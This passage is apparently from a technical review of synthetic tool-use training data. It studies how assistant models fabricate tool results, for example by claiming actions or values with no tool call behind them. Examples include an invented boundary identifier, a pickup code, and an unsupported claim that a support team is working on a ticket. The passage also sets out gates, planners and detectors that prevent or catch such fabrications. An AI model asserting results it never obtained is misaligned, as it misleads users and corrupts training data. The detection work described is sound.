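| Model | Runs with a tool call | Runs with a fabricated result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.5% | 18.0% |
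| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 76.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.0% | 10.5% |
| o3-mini | 88.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.0% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% | 0.0% |

Models that made no call in a larger share of runs generally had higher fabrication rates, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But a missing call doesn't always lead to an invented result. According to an LLM judge, Gemini-2.0-Flash fabricated results in 131 of its 190 runs without a call, while GPT-4o-mini did so in only 29 of 120.

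In the logs of the nine proprietary models, 462 of the 469 runs without a call had an action and a final answer in a single output. Gurram's harness had no stop sequence to cut off the output after the action, and its parser gave priority to the final answer. The run therefore ended before the action could execute, and the answer contained whatever result the model had expected. The same explanation is likely for the four open models, including Hermes-3, which had the highest rate, but it is unconfirmed because their step logs no longer exist.

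Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% under native function calling, where the model uses the structured call format it learned in training. Native function calling normally also supplies the argument schemas, which this harness left out, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the parser. Still, the rates in the table depend on the harness as well as the model, so they shouldn't be read as a ranking of the models' honesty.

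In a separate pilot, four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. They gave a confident answer without a successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Similar rates make sense if the failure occurs before any tool replies.

In both Gurram's study and ToolFlow's field-boundary dialogue, a program accepted a message and moved on although no tool had run. Gurram's proprietary models usually wrote out an action, which the harness ignored, while the field-boundary dialogue shows no action. The study is also directly relevant to pipelines that record agents using real tools. If the harness ends a run as soon as it sees a final answer, the recorded dialogues can contain results that the model asserted without running a tool, even though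 every tool message is genuine.

### How far the ToolFlow evidence goes

The direct evidence that ToolFlow produces fabricated replies comes from a copy made by Khandelwal and colleagues. They list ToolFlow as having no public code, so they rebuilt it from the prompts in the article. The prompts don't specify the scheduler or the filter, so either could have behaved differently in the original.

The copy also used a different model, GPT-5-mini, while Wang and colleagues picked at random among several versions of GPT-4 for each dialogue. GPT-4 may have followed the flight-booking example either more or less faithfully than GPT-5-mini. The copy was also the baseline that the newer pipeline had to beat, so the copy's makers had less reason to fine-tune it than the original team did.

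The filter is the biggest uncertainty. The original article reports removing dialogues with missing tool call turns, but it doesn't define the term or say how many dialogues were removed. Khandelwal and colleagues mention only the prompts when they describe their copy. At least one of their rebuilt dialogues contains no tool call, so they may have applied a weaker filter or none, although a dialogue consisting only of chitchat would also have no tool calls.

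The copy shows that the published prompts can produce fabricated replies, but the rate in the original 8,000 dialogues is unknown. The original team's quality scores don't measure it. GPT-4 gave 200 of those dialogues an average of 4.92 out of 5 for accuracy, but it was told to assume that everything the tool returned was accurate. A judge that followed this instruction would have accepted `boundary-67890`.

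## Preventing fabricated replies during generation

The field-boundary dialogue went wrong when the tool agent produced a reply without a tool call. A few lines of code in the scheduler can prevent this. Adding them takes far less work than building a new planner or getting access to live services, so it is the place to start.

### A gate in the scheduler

A gate is a program that parses each call, checks it against the tool's schema, and passes only valid calls to the tool agent. If an expected call is missing or malformed, the gate prompts the assistant agent again. In the pseudocode below, `choose_speaker` is the pipeline's existing rule for picking the next agent.

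```
note = ""
repeat up to 3 times:
    message = assistant_agent(dialogue, note)
    calls, error = parse_calls(message, tools)  # name, required arguments, types

    if calls and not error:
        add message to dialogue
        for each call in calls:
            reply = tool_agent(call, memory)
            add tool message (call.id, reply) to dialogue
        return "assistant speaks next"

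    if not calls and not error and choose_speaker(dialogue, message) == "user":
        add message to dialogue
        return "user speaks next"

    note = error or "No tool call found. Call a tool, or ask for what is missing."

discard dialogue
```

In the field-boundary case, the assistant agent first writes "Sure, defining the boundary for field field-12345 now." The parser finds no call and no syntax error. The pipeline's rule picks the tool agent, as it did in the original run, so neither `if` applies. The program discards the sentence and prompts the assistant agent again with the note attached.

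Suppose the second attempt calls a boundary tool with `field-12345` and the coordinates. The program passes this call to the tool agent, which may well return `boundary-67890` again, this time as an ordinary simulated reply. Later, the assistant agent asks for the farm's identifier. That message has no call either, but the pipeline's rule picks the user agent, so the question goes through on the first attempt.

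This code can't produce an unmatched tool message, because it writes tool messages only inside the loop over calls. The extra computation is small. Suppose the assistant agent omits a needed call with probability p on each attempt, and every omission triggers a retry. If attempts are independent, such a turn takes 1 + p + p² requests on average, and the program discards the dialogue with probability p³. At the omission rates in Soni's test, 11.8% to 28.5%, the gate would add 13% to 37% to the assistant agent's requests on turns that need a tool, and the program would discard 0.2% to 2.3% of dialogues at each such turn. These figures are rough because real attempts aren't independent.

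The note should stay out of the saved dialogue, since a deployed model won't receive it. The program should also save the same parsed call it gives the tool agent. Then, if the serving software loses a call, as vLLM did with some Kimi K2 calls, the pipeline retries instead of storing a reply without its call.

A strict gate removes malformed calls, but developers may want to keep them because a deployed model has to recover from its own mistakes. Khandelwal and colleagues use a program to add mistakes to finished dialogues. For example, it inserts a version of a call that lacks a required argument, then an error message, then the correct call. Each inserted error message follows an inserted call, so this step doesn't create unmatched tool messages.

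The gate does not catch a message in which the assistant agent claims a result that no tool returned. If the agent writes "Done, the boundary is set," the pipeline's rule will probably pick the user agent, and the program will accept the message. The retry might even make such claims more likely, since the agent can respond to a note about a missing step by claiming success. Adding "Do not report a result yet" to the note may help.

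### Stop sequences and native function calling

A stop sequence, such as "Observation:" in the Hugging Face lesson, takes one line of configuration and prevents an assistant agent from writing the tool's result itself after it writes a call.

The setting works only if the model writes that exact string. Gurram's proprietary models usually went straight from the action to a final answer, so a stop at "Observation:" would usually not have triggered. Stopping at the marker that closes a call is safer, if the format has one. Neither setting would have changed the field-boundary dialogue, because the assistant's message ended without a call. If one model writes the whole dialogue, adding a stop sequence makes the pipeline turn-by-turn, because the program has to take over after every call.

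Native function calling puts the call in its own field, so the scheduler doesn't have to search prose for it. Even with native calling, Qwen2.5-14B made no call in 6.5% of Gurram's runs, so the gate is still necessary.

This approach depends more on the serving software, because its parser now determines whether a call exists. Comparing the raw outputs with the parsed messages for a few dozen requests that clearly need a tool would immediately reveal a fault like the one in vLLM, so this check is worth doing before a large run.

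### Plans that contain the calls

ToolWeave's plan lists the calls, so the scheduler doesn't have to guess from each message whether one is due.

Khandelwal and colleagues start with a user goal and a sequence of tools that can achieve it. Their planner splits the sequence into groups, each of which serves one request from the user. For a simple chain of tools, a language model chooses the split; for branching sequences, fixed rules do. The planner then lays out each group in the same order:

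1. The user makes a request.
2. If arguments are missing, the assistant asks for them and the user answers.
3. The assistant makes each planned call.
4. The assistant summarises the results.

The planner chooses at random which arguments the user leaves out at first, so developers can control how often the assistant has to ask.

The plan also records where each argument comes from. In the published example, about a support ticket, the plan has 15 steps, five of which are tool calls. Step 4 calls `create_support_ticket` with two arguments from the user. Step 5 calls `get_ticket_details` with `$create_support_ticket.ticket_id`, the identifier that the previous tool will return. A program can therefore check that the call exists, that it names the right tool, and that the identifier matches the earlier reply.

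ToolWeave's dialogue synthesiser goes through the plan one step at a time, using a different prompt for each kind of step. The agent for each step receives the dialogue so far, the planned arguments and a memory of earlier values, and writes one message. The program then updates the memory and moves to the next step in the plan, so no rule has to infer from a message such as "Sure, defining the boundary" whether the user or the tool should speak next.

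The plan makes an omitted call less likely, but the published algorithm does not enforce it. The program adds whatever the agent writes to the dialogue without comparing it with the step. In the support-ticket example, the agents depart from the plan in several places. The plan has the user give an account identifier first and the assistant ask for a description of the problem, but in the dialogue the user describes the problem first and the assistant asks for the identifier. The agents also add arguments that the plan doesn't list. These departures do little harm, and all five planned calls appear in the right order. But an agent that can swap a question can presumably also drop a call, even though Khandelwal and colleagues found no invented assistant text in a sample of 200 dialogues. Combining the plan with a gate that accepts only a valid call to the named tool at each call step prevents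 this with little extra work.

Turn-level planning takes more work than a gate because it needs tool descriptions that document outputs as well as inputs, a graph of which outputs can feed which inputs, and extra model requests before the dialogue starts. The dialogues are also more uniform. They average 2.71 turns, compared with 6.28 in the rebuilt ToolFlow, and the planner has no step for small talk.

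Crouse and colleagues go further and generate the calls before any of the user's messages. In their method, DiGiT-TC, a model first writes a sequence of calls that suits an invented user, with placeholders where one call needs another's result. A program then keeps only the largest group of connected calls. In the cinema example, this removes a lookup of the film's genre, because the booking doesn't use the genre.

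A model then writes a request that the remaining calls would satisfy, but leaves some of those calls unmentioned. For example, the user asks for a cinema ticket without mentioning showtimes. In another example, the user gives the text and size for a business card, and the assistant has to create the card before it can add the text.

Because the request was written after the calls, it may not fit them. DiGiT-TC therefore includes a *back-translation* step, in which a model predicts the calls again from the request and the tools. If the new calls lack any of the original argument values, the program discards the example; otherwise it puts the new calls into the dialogue. A language model simulates the result of each call only after this step, and the program then replaces the placeholders with the returned values.

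In this order, a forgotten call can't lead to an unmatched tool message, because the program requests replies only for calls already on the list. Crouse and colleagues put the method's cost at about 1.5 cents per example, including rejected ones, or $75 for 5,000.

Its typical fault is a valid call that the user didn't request. In one failed example, generated without the instruction about which calls to leave unmentioned, a user asks for the identifier of the latest post on a Twitter account, and the assistant looks it up and then deletes the post. A gate would let both calls through. The back-translation step is meant to catch such mismatches, and it seems to help. A model trained on 2,000 examples scored 28.5% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley benchmark with the step and 25.4% without it, though that score doesn't measure fabricated replies.

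### Simulators with a memory or a validation stage

A gate or a plan can guarantee that a call precedes each reply, but the reply may still be wrong. How often replies are wrong depends on their source.

Zhao and colleagues give their tool agent a small invented database, which keeps facts consistent as long as the model reads it correctly. Much of the reliability comes from human work. People revised the generated tools and policies, and human annotators and DeepSeek-R1 filtered out invalid dialogues. This is feasible for about two thousand dialogues but would be expensive for a million.

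*SynthTools* replaces some of this labour with a validation stage. After the program checks the call's form, a language model checks its meaning, for example whether a start date falls before the end date or whether a customer exists in the stored data. If either check fails, the simulator returns an error. Otherwise it writes a result, using the stored data where possible.

In a manual check of 200 replies from the *SynthTools* simulator, 94% were correct. In a larger test scored by an LLM judge, 86% were correct. The simulator was most accurate on malformed calls, at 95.9%, because code mostly handles them. Its accuracy on fully valid calls was 82.5%. *SynthTools* attributes this mainly to some tool descriptions not specifying what should happen in a given case, so the simulator has to invent it.

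Most of the mistakes are fairly easy to tolerate. In 58.3% of them, the simulator returned an error for a valid call, and in another 31.5% the status was right but the content was wrong or malformed. In the remaining 10%, it reported success for a call that should have failed. These false successes are the most dangerous for training data, because the dialogue continues as if the call had worked.

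The developers dropped tools that the simulator handled badly, which reduced the collection from 85,447 to 73,883. Testing accounted for about 943,000 of the 977,000 tokens used on each set of 10 to 14 tools.

### Recorded outputs

Another option is to record what real tools return and replay it. In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model explore 993 tools on 240 live servers and stored every call with its output. They built the replay system for reinforcement learning and evaluation, but it could replace the tool agent in a pipeline that writes dialogues.

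When a new call arrives, a program first looks for a recorded call with the same input and returns its output unchanged. If it finds only similar calls, a language model compares them with the new one. If the difference doesn't matter, such as a plural search term, the model returns the recorded output. If the difference matters but is minor, such as a request for CSV instead of JSON, the model writes a new reply based on the recorded ones. For any other call, the system returns an error.

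Lu and colleagues counted the outcomes of 124,765 calls:

| Outcome | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Recorded output, identical input | 33.1% |
| Recorded output, chosen by the model | 18.4% |
| New reply written by the model | 13.8% |
| Error | 34.7% |

Byte-for-byte copies of real outputs made up 78.9% of the responses delivered (51.5 out of 65.3), but only 51.5% of all calls returned one. The first figure is higher because it excludes errors.

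Returning an error is a sensible default, since an invented result would be harder to spot. But the error can also be false, because the real service might have answered the call. Lu and colleagues argue that the errors mostly affect bad calls. They found that 66.8% of calls in failed attempts differed substantially from the recorded ones, while successful attempts contained far fewer such calls. However, a rejected call itself makes an attempt more likely to fail, which weakens this evidence. Anyone using such a system to write dialogues should check a sample of the errors before training a model on the dialogues.

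The recordings also limit which tools the data can cover. Lu and colleagues kept only servers that need no login and keep no state between calls, which excludes most bookings, refunds and account changes. Each task has only one user message. The project cost about $47,000, or $9 per task, which is 600 times the cost of a DiGiT-TC example. However, the $9 also covers a verified answer and a reusable environment, and some of the difference comes from using a more expensive model.

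### Live servers

Xu and colleagues used live servers for TOUCAN. A server can't return a result for a call it never received, so this setup doesn't need a separate check to block such results.

Using only servers that need no credentials leaves out widely used services such as Notion and GitHub. The filters remove runs in which a tool's reply failed, so the data contain fewer examples of coping with failure than real use would. The results also date from June 2025. Xu and colleagues say that real execution gives higher quality but is often slow and costly, and they plan to develop a model that simulates tools for people who can't afford to run real ones.

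### Simulation or execution?

The first argument for simulation is its coverage. *SynthTools* has more than 70 times as many tools as Firefly, including ones that change data. A simulator can cancel an order without affecting a customer, needs no access to private records, and can produce a fully booked flight whenever the developer wants one. Li and colleagues also showed that a model trained on simulated dialogues can do about as well as one trained on real ones.

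Executing tool calls produces more accurate replies than simulating them. A real service applies its own rules, returns its own terse errors and keeps records, so a program can check at the end whether, for example, an order was cancelled. Crouse and colleagues, who rely on simulation, expect their method to be less effective than using a working environment when a suitable one exists.

However, execution has no clear advantage over a gated simulator for preventing unmatched tool messages, since both require a call before they return anything. The gate also requires far fewer resources. The choice should depend on how much it matters that the replies are true, and it can differ from tool to tool. For example, one tool in *SynthTools* calculates option prices with the Black–Scholes formula. A few lines of code would give the exact price, so there is little reason to have a language model make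 one up. For a closed airline booking system, simulation may be the only practical choice.

### Faults that a gate lets through

The support-ticket dialogue from ToolWeave shows how a valid call can receive a false reply. The user's ticket has high urgency. When asked to find it, the assistant searches with the urgency set to `medium`, and the simulated tool returns the ticket anyway. A working search filter would have found nothing. A check on the order of messages would not flag the exchange, because the call is valid, the reply follows it, and the assistant reports the reply's contents. A tool agent that filtered the stored tickets with code would have avoided the error.

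The assistant then adds that the support team "is working to resolve it", which none of the tools had reported. Here it adds to a genuine reply, but an assistant can invent a whole result just as easily, and neither a gate nor a live server would detect either.

In the main part of the TOUCAN dataset, Xu and colleagues discard runs without a tool call. But a longer conversation needs only one genuine call to pass this filter, even if the assistant later makes up a result.

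Another part of the dataset contains questions that the available tools can't answer. For these, the filter keeps only runs with no tool calls, because the assistant should decline or find another way to help. Runs in which the assistant invents an answer without calling a tool also pass. An LLM judge then scores how completely the assistant fulfilled the request, and it could well score a confident invention above a refusal. These examples make up 40,000 of the 119,300 used for fine-tuning. Some may contain asserted results, but the filter's design alone doesn't show how many.

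A detailed plan offers some protection against fabricated replies. ToolWeave's plan lists the tool outputs that each summary should report, so a program could compare the assistant's message with those values before accepting it. Identifiers and dates are easy to compare, but a claim such as "the team is working on it" contains no value to look up, so the program would need some other way to judge it.

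## Checking finished dialogues and counting the defect

A finished data set usually includes the messages but not the generator's logs, so the checks can use only the messages. A structural check takes a fraction of a second per dialogue and finds nearly all unmatched tool messages. A grounding check needs more rules and finds many asserted results. An LLM judge can interpret sentences that neither program can handle, but it costs more and its mistakes are harder to predict. Running the checks in this order leaves the fewest messages for the judge to read.

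### Structural check

The program below reads a dialogue from the top and keeps a list of open calls, meaning calls that no tool message has answered yet.

```
open = []
for message in dialogue:
    if message.role is "user" or "assistant":
        for call in open: flag(call, "call without a reply")
        open = []

    if message.role is "assistant":
        for call in parse_calls(message):
            call.runnable = valid(call, tools)   # name, required arguments, types
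            add call to open

    if message.role is "tool":
        call = match(message, open)
        if there is no such call:
            flag(message, "unmatched tool message")
        else:
            remove call from open
            if not call.runnable and not is_error(message):
                flag(message, "success after a call that could not run")

for call in open: flag(call, "call without a reply")
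```

`match` compares identifiers if the tool message has one, and otherwise takes the oldest open call. `parse_calls` should also return broken calls, marked as not runnable, so that an error message after one passes the check.

The program empties the list whenever the user or the assistant speaks. Otherwise, an unanswered call from early in the dialogue could be matched to a fabricated reply much later. Some data sets store parallel calls as separate assistant messages, which need to be merged before the program runs.

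In the field-boundary dialogue, the assistant's first message contains no call, so the list is empty when the tool message with `boundary-67890` arrives. The program flags that message, the third of ten. The list stays empty until the eighth message, which calls `get_weather_forecast`. The ninth message answers that call, so the program reports no other faults.

This result depends on the parser. Each call in the published dialogue is plain text, with the tool's name followed by JSON in brackets. A parser that looks for calls in a separate field would find none and flag both tool messages. If the program flags every dialogue from one source, the parser is the first thing to check.

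The checking program needs testing too. Gurram wrote 24 tests for a similar program, using hand-made records and covering every verdict it could return. An easy test is to delete one call from each of a few hundred dialogues that pass, then confirm that the program flags all of them.

The flag for a tool call without a reply marks the reverse fault. *OpenVisTool* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which builds training data for models that crop and enlarge images, discards sessions with missing results before running any other test. Such a session is incomplete, but it contains a fabricated reply only if the assistant goes on to state a result.

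If the tools still exist and always return the same result for the same arguments, a program can also repeat each call and compare the replies. Gurram repeated the calls behind 10,396 stored replies and reproduced every one, except for dates that the forecasts take from the clock. Repeating calls catches replies that are in the right position but have the wrong content. It doesn't work for tools whose answers depend on earlier calls, such as Gurram's calendar, which several sessions shared at once.

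The structural check can't find asserted results. When the library's assistant invents a pickup code, the dialogue has no tool message to match, so the program reports nothing.

### Grounding check

A grounding check looks for the source of each value in the assistant's messages:

1. Collect the system message, the user's messages and the tool replies up to that point. Leave out any tool message that the structural check flagged.
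2. Extract the numbers, dates, times, identifiers and names from the assistant's message.
3. Convert both sets to the same format and look up each value.
4. Flag every value without a source.

The pickup code 4471 fails immediately because neither the user nor a tool supplied it. The exclusion in step 1 matters for the field-boundary dialogue, where the assistant reports the status "defined". That status does appear in a tool message, but the message is the fabricated one.

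Gurram's validator applies a stricter version of this check. It has the expected tool results, so it can require the answer to contain every value the user needed and also reject values without a source. It looks for particular types of value, including temperatures, prices, identifiers, drug names and event titles. A check on finished dialogues usually has no expected results to use, so it can only compare the messages with one another.

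The main difficulty is false alarms, because an honest assistant rarely copies a reply character for character:

| The assistant writes | The source contains | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22°C | `22.3` | Accept rounded values |
| $60 for both tickets | Two prices of $30 | Accept totals, averages, minimums and maximums |
| August 27, 2025 | `2025-08-27T21:24:05Z` | Convert dates and times to one format |
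| 72°F | `22.2` and the unit C | Convert units |
| "1." at the start of a line | Nothing | Remove list numbers before extracting values |

Gurram tested a simple program that blocked an agent's answer if it contained a number that no tool had returned. It blocked 62 answers from GPT-4o-mini. In a matching run without the program, the model got 24% of those tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks, so the program did worse than blocking answers at random. Gurram attributes this partly to the program flagging list numbers and the separate parts of dates. The test measured wrong answers, not fabricated ones, but the same false alarms would affect a data filter.

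The remedies in the table can make the check too lenient. A tool reply with ten numbers has 1,023 possible sums, so a program that accepts any of them will accept many invented values. Accepting only totals over a complete list is safer. Small numbers can also match by accident, as when a "2" in an invented answer matches the 2 in an unrelated date.

Sometimes the program can't check a call without the tool's documentation. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of an invented argument in which the user asks to charge $201.40 and the assistant's call contains `payment_amount: 20140`. That amount is correct if the tool expects cents, as many payment systems do, but 100 times too large if it expects dollars.

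A value can also match its source while the statement around it is invented. In a generated finance dialogue from *FinToolSyn* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks what will drive the growth of a company's energy storage business. The printed tool reply gives the planned capacity as `1200`, without a unit, and the assistant reports "1,200 MWh". An earlier tool reply says that the company's patent applications grew by 35%, and the assistant turns this into annual growth. Neither the unit nor the word "annual" has a source.

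Claims such as "Done, the boundary is set" contain no value. To check these, the program needs a list of the tools that change something, such as a booking or an order. It can then flag a message that uses a word like "booked", "cancelled" or "sent" if no successful call to such a tool came before it. Gurram's validator similarly compares the agent's claims with the changes its calls made. But a word list doesn't distinguish "I've cancelled your order" from "you cancelled your order last week", and it doesn't catch "I've just checked, and it's still open" when the status comes from an old reply.

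### LLM judges and filter rules

A judge, usually a language model, has to read the sentences that remain. It should see the whole dialogue and the list of tools, and answer one narrow question about each suspicious message, such as "Which earlier call produced this result?" If it has to answer with a message number, a program can confirm that the message exists and contains a call.

Published rubrics tend to be broader. ToolFlow's scoring instructions, which Khandelwal and colleagues reprint, use separate 1-to-5 scales for naturalness, coherence, helpfulness and accuracy. A tool result that appears before any call counts against coherence, as does an assistant message that promises an action instead of making the call. In the plainest example, the user asks for a support ticket and the next message is the tool's `{"ticket_id": "12345"}`. An invented restaurant reservation counts against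 accuracy instead.

These scores are hard to turn into a count of fabricated replies. Coherence also covers whether the user's requests fit together, so a score of 2 doesn't identify the fault. In one of the rubric's examples of poor coherence, the user asks for the capital of France and then of Germany, and the assistant answers both correctly. A judge that follows this example could mark down sound dialogues.

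Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Quantity*, use rules that are closer to the fault. Their pipeline, TDScaling, writes tool-use dialogues for coding agents, and a language model then decides whether each one is suitable for training. It must reject a dialogue in any of these cases:

- Specific numbers or facts appear without a tool result behind them.
- The assistant predicts values before the tool has run.
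- A tool result contradicts what the assistant said before the call.

The rule against predictions would cover an assistant that writes a call and its result in the same message. But the rule on numbers, taken literally, would also reject an order number the user supplied.

Chen and colleagues give all their agents a related instruction during generation, which allows prices, fees and measurements only if they come from a tool result in the current turn. This rule is too strict to reuse as a filter because it would reject a dialogue in which the assistant correctly repeated a price from three turns earlier.

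In FinToolSyn, a supervising model checks that the assistant's final answer is grounded in the tool agent's output, that the arguments fit the tool's schema, and that the dialogue follows its plan. The pipeline discards fewer than 10% of its dialogues, most often because the assistant used the wrong format for a company's stock code. Annotators with at least three years' experience in finance accepted 94.2% of a random sample, but they assessed the choice of tools, the arguments and the responses together, so the figure doesn't measure grounding alone. Huang and colleagues print the dialogue with the invented unit as an example of their output, which suggests that the supervising model accepts small additions.

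*WebShaper* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a web-search agent attempt each question five times. It kept only runs that reached the correct answer without tool call errors, then removed those in which the agent guessed a tool's result or was severely repetitive, leaving 5,000 runs. The separate filter for guessed results is necessary because an agent can guess a search result and still answer correctly.

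Xiang and colleagues test whether the tool results helped by having a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, answer each question four times from the image alone and four times with the recorded calls and results. They keep a run in the data set only if the second set has at least one more correct answer than the first. This is a good way to remove pointless tool calls, but it wouldn't detect fabricated replies, because an invented result that happens to contain the right answer would help the smaller model just as much as a real one. Xiang and colleagues avoid this problem by running the tools.

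### How accurate the checks are

Gurram measured how well a rule-based program finds agents that state a tool's result without having received one. The program examined 734 runs without a tool call, and the language model GPT-4.1-mini judged the same runs. The published rates work out to these counts:

| | Judge: fabricated | Judge: not fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Program: fabricated | 319 | 12 |
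| Program: not fabricated | 118 | 285 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged runs that have the fault, here 319 of 331, or 96.4%. *Recall* is the share of faulty runs that the program flags, here 319 of 437, or 73.0%. The judge originally marked another 44 runs as fabricated, but their answers consisted only of placeholders. If these count as fabricated, recall falls to 66.3%.

So the program is rarely wrong when it flags a run, but it misses between a quarter and a third of the faults. Both figures depend on the judge being correct, and Gurram calls them provisional until people have labelled the runs. They also come from an easier task than checking a finished data set. All 734 runs lacked a tool call, so the program never had to check whether a genuine call earlier in the dialogue supported the claim.

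For agreement between two judges, researchers usually report Cohen's *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each gave as many "yes" and "no" verdicts as before but assigned them to cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

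Gurram's validator and the majority of three annotators both judged whether 85 agent runs were correct. Both said yes to 19 and no to 48, so pₒ is 67/85, or 0.788. The validator said yes 24 times and the annotators 32 times, which gives

pₑ = (24/85)(32/85) + (61/85)(53/85) = 0.554

and κ = (0.788 − 0.554) / (1 − 0.554) = 0.53. The raw agreement of 79% sounds high, but more than half of it is what chance would produce.

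Kappa doesn't show whether the validator or the annotators were right. When Gurram compared the 18 disagreements with the tools' correct outputs, the outputs matched the validator's judgment in 16 cases and the annotators' in none. The other two were ambiguous. In one of them, the agent had created an event called "All Hands Meeting" instead of "All Hands". A single person settled these cases, and Gurram had developed the validator partly on the same data, so the result may overstate the validator's accuracy. Still, these limitations are unlikely to account for a 16 to 0 split.

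All three annotators gave the same verdict on 91 of the full set of 100 runs, so they were not careless. But a task description such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" doesn't contain the tool's output, so an invented temperature that is plausible for the city looks the same as a real one.

LLM judges had the same difficulty. When Gurram corrupted the agents' first calls, the share of wrong answers rose by 22.0 percentage points according to the validator, but by only 2.5 points according to a panel of three LLM judges that compared each answer with the task description.

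The wording of the prompt also had a large effect on agreement with the annotators. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, with a mean of 0.49. Changing only the prompt moved a single judge's kappa by 0.23 to 0.39. The 0.72 is probably too high, because Gurram wrote that prompt after looking at the sample. A majority vote of the panel of three reached a kappa of 0.41, lower than the 0.54 its best member, GPT-4o-mini, reached alone.

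These kappas measure agreement on whether an answer is correct, so they don't measure accuracy at spotting fabricated replies. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o agreed at 0.92 on the narrower question of whether a run without a tool call contained a fabricated result, which supports asking narrow questions. But both models come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people who can see the tool's output.

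### ToolWeave's count

Khandelwal and colleagues counted several kinds of hallucination in 200 random dialogues from each of three data sets: their own ToolWeave, their rebuilt version of ToolFlow, and ToolDial, which GPT-4o wrote from 21 fixed conversation patterns. The category closest to fabricated replies is "assistant text output hallucination".

A sample of 200 leaves some uncertainty about the full data set. For an observed share p among n dialogues, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

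(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Data set | Dialogues with the fault | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ToolFlow, rebuilt | 151 of 200 (75.5%) | 69.1% to 80.9% |
| ToolDial | 49 of 200 (24.5%) | 19.1% to 30.9% |
| ToolWeave | 0 of 200 (0%) | 0% to 1.9% |

The intervals are far apart, so random sampling can't explain the differences. Differences in labelling could, but they are much harder to assess. The paper neither defines the category nor explains who or what assigned the labels.

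The category also differs from fabricated replies. Judging by its name, it would cover any statement the assistant invents, including additions to a genuine reply and misreported values as well as asserted results. It may exclude unmatched tool messages, since the tool agent writes those. The field-boundary dialogue could count either way, because the assistant's text faithfully repeats an invented tool message. The 75.5% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on ToolFlow's rate of fabricated replies.

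The paper's other results suggest that the hallucination label covers more than the faults described in the scoring instructions. Under those instructions, a dialogue in which the assistant invents information must score 1 or 2. If the 75.5% of ToolFlow's dialogues labelled as hallucinated had all scored 2 or less, the average accuracy score would have been at most 2.74, even if all the others had scored 5. The reported average is 3.27, so at most 58% of the dialogues can have scored 2 or less, and many of those labelled as hallucinated probably scored 3 or better. Either the judge was lenient or the label includes minor faults. It is also unclear which model was the judge, because it is given as GPT-5-mini in the main text and Llama-3-405B-Instruct in the appendix.

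ToolWeave reports no cases in this category in 200 dialogues. That would be surprising if the category covered remarks like the unsupported one about the support team in the support-ticket dialogue. The labelling must have left out small additions like this one, or the example must be unusual.

The figures also seem to have been reported carelessly. According to the introduction, more than half of the dialogues from earlier pipelines contain invented arguments, but the table of results shows invented argument values in 46.5% of the ToolFlow dialogues and 4.5% of the ToolDial ones. The introduction's figure may come from the share of ToolDial dialogues with a hallucination of any kind, which is 53.5%.

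Khandelwal and colleagues were also comparing their own method with its rivals, though this doesn't make the count wrong. The large gap between ToolFlow and ToolWeave is consistent with their designs, and only an enormous labelling error could reverse it. But the individual percentages are too poorly documented to use as defect rates for other data sets.

An independent audit would be better evidence, but the audits that Gurram describes cover benchmarks, not training data. One found that in Gurram's own task files, the stored list of correct calls contradicted the user's question in 360 of 945 tasks. In many of these, the program that wrote the tasks had picked a product or a date at random for the question, then picked at random again for the answer. Gurram also cites another team's audit of tool-calling benchmarks, which found substantial disagreement between automatic scoring and human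 judgment.

Auditing a public training set for unmatched tool messages would be easier, because the structural check requires neither a language model nor the original pipeline. Anyone could run it on every dialogue in ToolDial and publish an exact count. A data set of recorded server calls, such as TOUCAN, would be a useful control because it should contain almost no unmatched tool messages. A high count there would probably come from a parser or conversion error.

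### Estimating how many faults remain

Asserted results need an estimate instead of an exact count, because every detector misses some and raises false alarms. If a detector flags F dialogues, with precision P and recall R, then the number of bad dialogues is

B = F × P / R.

Suppose a data set has 10,000 dialogues and a detector flags 800 of them. At the 96.4% precision reported in Gurram's study, 800 × 0.964 = 771 of the flagged dialogues are defective. At the study's higher recall of 73%, the full data set contains 771 / 0.73 = 1,056 defective dialogues, or 10.6%. Removing the flagged dialogues leaves 9,200, of which 285, or 3.1%, are defective. At the lower recall of 66.3%, the full data set contains 1,163 defective dialogues, and 392 remain after removal, or 4.3% of the 9,200.

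This calculation has a serious weakness. Precision depends on how common the fault is, and nearly 60% of the runs in Gurram's comparison had it. The detector's *false alarm rate*, the share of sound dialogues that it flags, is more likely to carry over to another data set. In Gurram's study it was 12 of 297, or 4%. If b is the true share of bad dialogues and a is the false alarm rate, the share that the detector flags is

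f = bR + (1 − b)a, so b = (f − a) / (R − a).

For the same 800 flagged dialogues, this gives b = (0.08 − 0.04) / (0.73 − 0.04) = 5.8%, or about 580 bad dialogues. The detector catches 423 of them and also flags 377 sound ones, so its precision is 53%. About 157 (1.7%) of the 9,200 unflagged dialogues are bad.

The two estimates differ by almost a factor of two, although both use figures from the same study. The second uses the better assumption, but recall and the false alarm rate can also change with the tools, the language or the style of the dialogues. Figures from another study are therefore good enough for deciding whether a problem deserves attention, but not for reporting a defect rate.

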